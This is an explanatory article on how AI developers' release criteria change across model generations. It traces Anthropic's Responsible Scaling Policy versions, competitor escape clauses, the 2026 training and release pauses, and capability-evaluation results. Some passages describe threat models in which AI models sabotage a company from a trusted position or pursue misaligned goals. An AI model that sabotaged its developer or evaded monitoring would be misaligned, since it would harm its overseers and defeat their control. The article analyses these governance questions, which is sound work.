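# Do AI release criteria stay consistent across successive model generations?

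## What a release criterion consists of and how it can change

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The dangers they most often share are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out large cyberattacks, or that it could do AI research at the level of a human expert and so speed up AI development. Each framework contains release criteria, the conditions a model must meet before the developer lets customers or the public use it.

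The idea dates from 2023, when METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed it as a way to keep protective measures ahead of any dangerous abilities AI systems turned out to have. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the framework's most notable feature as a promise to pause training or delay release whenever a model's abilities outran the company's safety procedures. OpenAI published its own framework later that year, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

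That same month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of promises, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each signatory to publish a framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. If a company cannot keep the risk below its thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories said their approaches "may evolve" and promised to explain publicly any changes and the reasons for them. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Assessing Risk Relative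 to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen because it includes Shanghai AI Lab. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the signatories that had not published a framework when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### From a test result to a release decision

Many of the promises in these documents are if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that determined users must reliably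 fail to get such advice out of the released model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

Testers can't measure this capability directly, because that would require people to make and release weapons. Instead, they can ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. To allow for error, a developer can also apply the safeguards early, when tests suggest that the model is close to having the capability.

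The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually decide whether to release a model. The developer tests the model before adding safeguards and compares the results with its thresholds. If it cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, it adds the safeguards, often has specialists try to break them, and then assesses the remaining risk. Someone with authority in the company then decides whether to release the model. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, though they had not shown that it had. The decision to add safeguards therefore depends heavily on whether the developer must show that the model has reached a threshold or that it has not.

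### One criterion taken apart

Suppose that an imaginary developer publishes this rule:

> Before we release any new model to the public, we will test whether it substantially helps people with a science degree produce a known biological weapon, beyond what internet search and textbooks give them. We will run a planning exercise in which some volunteers use the model and others have only search and textbooks. If those with the model succeed at least 10 percentage points more often, we will release it only behind filters that block requests for such help, and only once its weights are safe from theft by criminal groups.

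The rule can move in five places. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the other four alone.

| Part | In the rule | A possible change | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the threshold | People with a science degree | People with no scientific training | A model that helps graduates but not beginners no longer reaches the threshold |
| Test | A planning exercise | Laboratory work with a harmless organism | A model that plans well but cannot guide hands-on work no longer reaches it |
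| Baseline | Search and textbooks | Search, textbooks and the AI models already on sale | A new model reaches it only by beating existing models by 10 points |
| Safeguards | Filters and protected weights | Filters alone | The developer can release sooner, with weights that are easier to steal |
| Coverage | New models, before public release | Also models that only staff use | The developer tests more models, and tests them earlier |

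A single adjective in a criterion can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a "substantial" increase in risk as anything greater than detectable. By that definition, a rise of two points would count if the exercise had enough volunteers to detect it. A threshold is looser still when it doesn't specify the attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that developers often don't say whether they mean a novice or an expert, and that their tests can underestimate the risk as a result.

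The test is the easiest part to change unnoticed. A developer that publishes only the threshold and lets its staff choose the exercise can swap the exercise without revising the framework. Even if the exercise stays the same, the score depends on how hard the testers work to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools and further training for the task. Less effort lowers the score, which makes the model look safer.

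It matters whether a safeguard rule requires a specific measure or a result. The imaginary rule requires filters, and an outsider can check whether they exist. The Carnegie example requires that the safeguards stop determined users. This is closer to what matters, but only a serious attempt to break the safeguards can confirm it. A developer working to a result can replace one measure with another and believe, rightly or wrongly, that the protection is as good as before.

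Release criteria differ in which stages they cover as well as which models. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. A rule that applies only at release does not limit what a company does with a model internally.

### Relaxed, tightened, reinterpreted

A developer has *relaxed* a release criterion if it would have to do less to release the same model, with the same abilities, under the new criterion than under the old one. It has *tightened* the criterion if it would have to do more. Neither term implies a judgment about whether the change was wise.

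A developer *reinterprets* a criterion when it applies the same words differently. The imaginary rule covers "any new model", but the developer might decide that an upgraded version of last year's model is not new, and skip the exercise. The test results can also be read in two ways. If volunteers using a model do better by 8 points, with a margin of error of 5 points either way, the true figure could be anything from 3 to 13. A developer that thinks it must rule the threshold out will add the filters, while one that thinks it may wait for proof will not. Both readings fit the published wording, so a developer that moves from the first to the second makes its rule much weaker without editing it. A new reading can also make a rule stricter.

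Some revisions strengthen a criterion in one way and weaken it in another, for instance by extending a rule to internal models while dropping the protection of weights. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of successive framework versions, records such a case as a weakening and flags it as mixed. This convention is cautious, and other researchers could reasonably choose a different one. Zhu also counts some changes outside the five parts above, namely in who has to act, how much the developer discloses, and whether it "must" or "may" do something. Changing "must" to "may" leaves the threshold, test, baseline, safeguards and coverage unchanged but makes them all optional.

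### Marginal risk and what rivals release

The third row of the table needs more explanation because a baseline can change without anyone deciding to change it. Marginal risk is the risk with the model minus the baseline, which is the risk already present from other available models and tools. This is a reasonable measure because a model that repeats what any library holds adds little danger and because, as Williams and colleagues point out, differences are easier to measure than the total risk of a rare catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers should state the difference in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

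A threshold for added risk can miss a cumulative increase when the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose 5 volunteers in 100 succeed at the planning exercise with search and textbooks, and three successive models raise this to 13, 21 and 29. The second model is 16 points above the pre-AI baseline of search and textbooks, so it crosses the 10-point threshold. With a post-AI baseline, which includes the best model already on sale, each model adds only 8 points and none crosses the threshold, although nearly six times as many volunteers succeed by the end. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look safe while the cumulative danger becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

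Older industries often avoid the problem by fixing a limit on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. That limit stays the same even if another manufacturer's aircraft become less safe. AI developers use capabilities as a proxy for risk partly because they have no accident record from which to derive such a limit.

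A competitor clause goes further than a baseline by allowing a developer to lower its safeguards if a rival releases, or is about to release, a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. The developer's threshold stays the same and its model still reaches it, but the safeguards it must then apply are weaker. The usual defence is that attackers would use the rival's model instead, so strict safeguards would cost the developer money without protecting anyone. The Carnegie Endowment, which calls such provisions "escape clauses", gives a different reason, which is that careful developers might otherwise fall behind careless ones in a high-stakes race.

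Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. They object that a developer can honestly use such a clause to justify weaker safeguards only if it establishes that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The developer can see little of the rival's testing or safeguards, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. This justification also assumes that attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. It fails more clearly for accidents, because harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. It is strongest for misuse that a well-known rival model already makes easy. A clause limited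 to that case would be much less worrying than a general one, which can let the least careful company set the standard for the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a similar danger in counting models that rivals have yet to release, because each company could behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

### Telling learning from weakening

A criterion can change without getting worse. Developers wrote the first thresholds for abilities that no model yet had and nobody had measured. When Anthropic announced its first framework, it expected that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary. It later wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the properties of future models unusually hard to anticipate. A developer that kept every early test would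 be consistent but would end up measuring the wrong thing.

The timing makes this hard to judge from outside. The quick tests are easier than the real task, so improving models will eventually pass them, perhaps well before they are dangerous. METR (2024) accepts that the right response will then often be to pause and build a better test, rather than to take expensive precautions against a risk that may not exist. But the developer would be building the new test just when it has the most to lose from a strict result, and METR warns of intense pressure to design one that gives the desired answer. In the imaginary case, a model beats the baseline by 12 points, and the company's biologists then report that volunteers who plan well still fail in the laboratory. Replacing the planning exercise with laboratory work may be good science, but it also means the company no longer has to apply the filters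 to the model.

To tell which of the two had happened, an outsider would need to see:

- the old and new versions of both the rule and the test, with a list of what changed. Zhu cites an earlier assessment of the twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for the point that without changelogs an outsider cannot distinguish adaptation from weakening;
- the date of the change, set against the date of the results. A developer that replaces the exercise before testing its next model does not know whom the change will favour;
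- the finding that prompted the change, in enough detail for other specialists to dispute it;
- the model's score on the old test as well as the new one, which would show whether the release depended on the switch;
- who approved the change, and whether anyone independent saw the evidence that the company kept private.

The Seoul signatories promised to give reasons for their changes, which covers only part of this list. A developer can sincerely explain a change without reporting the score on the old test. On the last item, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before a model is released, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the leading developers' frameworks had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical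 thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

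## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a promise to pause to published risk reports

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It keeps the old versions on its website with short notes on the revisions, and the changelog at the back of version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives fuller reasons for most of them. Anthropic also provides redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for the two rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, so the largest changes are the hardest to trace.

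### The promise of 2023

Anthropic modeled version 1.0 on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

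Each level had two sets of measures. Containment measures had to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model. At ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company. At ASL-3, these had to keep world-class experts from getting seriously useful help from the model after at least dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous topic. The promise to pause or delay applied whenever Anthropic could not meet these requirements in time, and the company committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

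Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed for tests that would give a warning while real danger was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. A model just below the warning level at one test would then be at about four times that level by the next, still short of the danger point. But if danger actually began at three times the warning level, a model could become dangerous between two tests.

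If a model triggered a test and the next level's containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it was a false alarm, the company would write new tests and revise the policy before resuming. If the alarm was real, it would resume only after defining the next level and putting the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. The false-alarm rule let Anthropic replace a test just after a model had triggered it, but only with the board's approval and in a published revision.

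Anthropic measured added risk against search engines and textbooks and kept other companies' language models out of the baseline, to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Ordinary commercial competition was not a reason to loosen its rules. Anthropic would loosen them in response to other developers only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

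### The first year's shortfalls and version 2.0

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced this text with version 2.0 and published a review of how well it had kept to the first. Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- In the same round, staff had replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified with others they thought better. On one reading, they should have revised the policy first.
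- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods for drawing out a model's best performance. Examples were letting the model reason step by step, and sampling many answers and keeping the best.
- Staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

The three days hardly matter, and Anthropic said its teams had used them to improve elicitation. The last two items are more serious because they affect whether a low score is meaningful. Weak elicitation lowers the score, and without a known buffer nobody can tell how far a passing model is from danger. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It had disclosed the elicitation gaps in an internal report, and capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It conceded that current techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, which means the 2023 safety calculation had relied on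 a number that nobody knew how to measure.

The list was candid, but in three of the four cases Anthropic responded by changing the rule. It extended the test interval to six months of accumulated improvements, though it kept the fourfold compute trigger. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance and replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further development would affect results. For the elicitation gap, it changed only its practice, by systematically tracking what the tests lacked. Anthropic's plausible explanation for the longer interval is that the three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The change is still a relaxation by the definition used here, and an outsider can't easily check whether the extra three months led to better tests.

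Anthropic's changelog lists further changes, some stricter and some looser. The company now had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, instead of running fixed tests. This is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also lets the developer choose the evidence. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. It demoted the old threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because it now thought that replication at the original level did not call for ASL-3. It also rewrote the ASL-3 requirements as results to achieve, replacing the specific measures listed in version 1.0.

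None of the eleven headings in the changelog entry for version 2.0 mentions that Anthropic widened its exception for competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this change. A footnote in version 2.0 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would press the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Judged by the changelog, this was a silent revision, a material change that the developer's own account does not identify. It was also arguably the most consequential edit of that year, because every safeguard in the policy now depended to some degree on what other companies did.

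None of this appeared on the policy's opening page. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) began by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Both 2025 versions opened with the same sentence.

### Two revisions in the weeks before Claude Opus 4

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describing the changes on its website as "minor updates". The new version added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two. It also dropped the promise to define each safety level before building a model that needed the one below it. Anthropic acknowledges this in the changelog, saying that the promise added needless complexity because thresholds do not come in neat groups.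 In the website note, it mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The timing matters because the old promise's deadline was close. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards less than eight weeks later, and the promise would have required it to define ASL-4 tests by then. The new thresholds partly defined those tests, but Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, as Williams and Freund note.

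Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed on 14 May and changed only a footnote about insiders. The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Previously, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, including those acting for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

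This change relaxes the safeguards part of the criterion, and the company disclosed it properly, with a redline and a reason. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one trick that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights. With models that automate research, the worry is that they might sabotage the company from within, and securing the weights does little to prevent that.

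The argument has some force, but it is incomplete. Anyone who stole the weights and posted them online would also give many people an unguarded model, and would do so permanently, whereas a company can patch a jailbreak. The argument therefore depends on insider theft being unlikely, and excluding insiders from the standard removes a reason to keep it unlikely. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic knew which model the change would help, and its explanation leaves open whether it could have met the standard as previously written. The edit was minor if it could have, but otherwise it spared the company from having to delay the model or release it in breach of the policy.

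### What version 3.0 replaced

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Its two-sentence changelog entry refers readers to a blog post, in which Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing the company to build classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and with encouraging other developers to write their own frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this had mostly not happened.

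Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in testing, because its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the risk neither clearly low nor clearly high. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. The second reason was political, since governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that some of the safeguards required at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had judged its own top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that doing so would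 have undermined the policy's purpose.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks all developers should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second set of measures "unilaterally".

| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
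|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | Apply safeguards of that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
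| Carry out sabotage from a trusted position, for instance inside an AI company | Describe its abilities, the monitoring and the risk in published reports | Make a strong argument that it will not |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, above all AI research | Work on ambitious security projects, log and analyse its AI development, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near SL4 |

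In the first and third rows, Anthropic also expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee it. The gap between that standard and Anthropic's own commitments is widest in the last row, where the danger is greatest. Anthropic had earlier promised security for its next tier that corresponded to SL4, the level meant to stop states from stealing weights. It now recommends SL4 for everyone and promises to run research projects itself.

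Two kinds of document have replaced Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades itself on them. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because it has failed to reach it. The second, a risk report, is due every three to six months. It must describe the company's models, their safeguards and the remaining danger, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It also covers models used only inside the company when these pose significantly more risk than the public ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies'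 models are dangerous anyway, the board and the company's oversight trust must also approve it.

Version 3.0 changed the type of release criterion. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to bring its safeguards to a certain state before releasing a model that had reached a threshold. For anything beyond the ASL-3 protections Anthropic already had, version 3.0 instead requires it to reach a judgment and explain it. The rewrite didn't make any existing model easier to release, but it greatly relaxed the requirements for future, more dangerous models while increasing disclosure.

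In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay. The most likely situation is probably that several companies will be close together and at least one will have weak safeguards, in which case the appendix requires nothing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the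 information to tell which situation it is in.

The policy has changed how competitors' behavior affects the standard Anthropic must meet. In 2023, competitors' recklessness did not excuse a lower standard except in a global emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could cite that recklessness as a reason to lower its initially high standard. Since February 2026, the company has started from a lower standard, which it has to exceed only if competitors are careful or far behind.

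### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as needed to keep risks low. He stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, said that the highest security standards were not currently achievable, and thought sufficient regulation unlikely. The company also argued that if admitting that a model has reached a threshold leads to ruinous costs or a halt, staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't, and that requiring only an honest report removes that pressure. This is a good argument, and it is more than hypothetical because Anthropic was having trouble ruling thresholds out by early 2026.

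Critics objected to the word "implied". Many people had understood the promise as binding, and some complained that Anthropic had let it appear firmer than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct this impression, but point out that the 2024 footnote had already made every commitment conditional in principle. "Implied" is wrong for version 1.0, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause". After October 2024, the promise on the first page was subject to an exception in a footnote. People who felt misled in 2026 had a fair complaint, but most of the change they objected to had happened sixteen months earlier.

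Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects Anthropic's argument against stopping alone, which is that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead because it can push the others towards better practice. He replies that a company that races to set an example also makes the others race, and that this is not worth it if the example is, as he thinks, still "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees but thinks the example would have less effect from there. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is partly causing the collective action problem it cites. How much depends on how far competitors would slow down if Anthropic did, and nobody in this dispute has good evidence on that.

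Williams and Freund were at first hostile to the rewrite but came to support it cautiously after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer something else. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise attracts scrutiny in a way that a frank report does not. They also say that a company which sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions is "grading its own homework", and they worry that other developers will copy the weakening without the transparency.

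The collective action argument covers safeguards that a company can't afford or achieve alone, so it doesn't apply to ASL-3, which Anthropic says it implemented at reasonable cost. Anthropic could also have kept a firm promise to withhold any model whose ASL-3 protections were not working and made only the higher levels conditional. It does promise to maintain those protections, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would pause if it couldn't maintain them. They list other promises that it might have made with little burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

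### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the new text four times in less than five months. Most of the edits concerned the research and weapons thresholds, outside reviewers and the trust, but a few bear on the dispute over pausing. In April 2026, after readers had commented on the rewrite, Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. By version 3.4, Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases that the appendix did not cover. Anthropic described the April edit as mostly clarification, which seems right, since the company did not need a policy to be free to pause. The later promise to strongly consider pausing is nearly impossible to break.

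Later versions loosened some reporting rules and tightened another. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to critique each risk report, whereas version 3.4 requires only that the company solicit internal feedback. The changelog for version 3.1 lists a change in how Anthropic uses that feedback, but the website note on the same version refers to two minor updates and does not mention this change. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance would have seen it. Anthropic explained that some material had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. In exchange, it must now disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version.

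Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers no longer have to compare texts to find them. It makes the case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in eight numbered claims, many of them qualified as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and then lists ways the case could be wrong. Specialists can challenge each step of this argument, which they couldn't do with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold. But the argument doesn't set a point at which Anthropic must decide against releasing a model.

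The non-binding goals have also had some effect. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects on its Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers. The goal was to match the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic made that comparison itself, using bounties it had run between April and September.

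### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had slowed down. News reports conflated several decisions, but the six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

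Anthropic had separately paused general releases of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers that block misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

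Amodei presented all this as the company's choice, and the policy's text supports him. Version 3.4 requires a delay only for a highly capable model, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are all demonstrably careful. However, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written item on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its listing. A written provision may therefore have applied that month, but Amodei attributed the training delay to a standard the company had "recently decided" on, not to a threshold.

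The pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the rewrite, that Anthropic will do only what its written policy requires. They came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and may have gone further than that promise required. Version 1.0 required it to stop training when a test was triggered or its safeguards fell behind a defined level. Anthropic says it delayed this training run because it wanted to do better.

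It is harder to say how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause, announced so publicly, would provoke a whistleblower. Investors were untroubled, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The delay is weak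 evidence about what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its position, though none of this makes the delay a sham.

A written rule would have let outsiders check the decision. Under version 1.0, they would have known which result triggered a pause and which safeguards ended it, and they could have accused the company of breaking its word if it carried on. Here the trigger was a standard that Anthropic set for itself, and Johnson quotes the condition for extending the delay as "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic would have broken no rule if it had trained the model in November as planned. Amodei (2026) makes a larger promise of the same type in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but only Anthropic can know when that condition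 holds.

The pause in releases is the more telling of the two, because a rule for it would have been easy to write. Under the 2023 policy, a model stayed unreleased until experts tried and failed to break its safeguards. The written minimum in version 3.4 is classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic built for ASL-3. Amodei was evidently holding new models to a higher standard, which suggests that by November 2026 Anthropic's actual standard for releases was stricter than its published one. A stricter unpublished standard is better than a looser one, but customers, competitors and regulators can't read it, and Anthropic can lower it without revising the policy.

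## How Anthropic judged its thresholds from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it had not established whether the model needed them and could not rule it out. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold or "act as though the model has surpassed" it.

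This rule requires the developer to keep safeguards in place when the evidence is uncertain, and Anthropic has followed it for this threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, reports that the model scored 0.77 on a test of planning how to acquire a virus. That was below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable and below its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic could have cited this result as a reason to drop the safeguards, but it kept them because it would assume that the model had reached the threshold unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary.

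Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) narrowed the wording of this threshold to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", so it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The change did not affect the safeguards on any of these models, since biology was always the main concern.

### The tests for AI research stop working

The policy's other main threshold in 2025 concerned AI research. A model reached it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who worked only remotely. The company would then need ASL-3 security. It would also have to write an argument, called an affirmative case, identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. A higher threshold, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development, required even stronger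 security.

Anthropic could quickly rule out both if a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because such a model could not automate a researcher's job either. The company therefore gave each model a set of research tasks and worked out how many hours of human effort different scores corresponded to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and the June system card show what happened to these tests.

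| Task | Equivalent human effort | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make low-level code run faster | 200× is 8 hours, 300× is 40 hours | 252× | 190× | 399× | 431× |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | Below 5.3 is 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Make a small language model train faster | Above 4× is 4 to 8 hours | 16× | 31× | 61× | 70× |
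| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | Above 12 is 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Write a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 90% is 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% | 85% |

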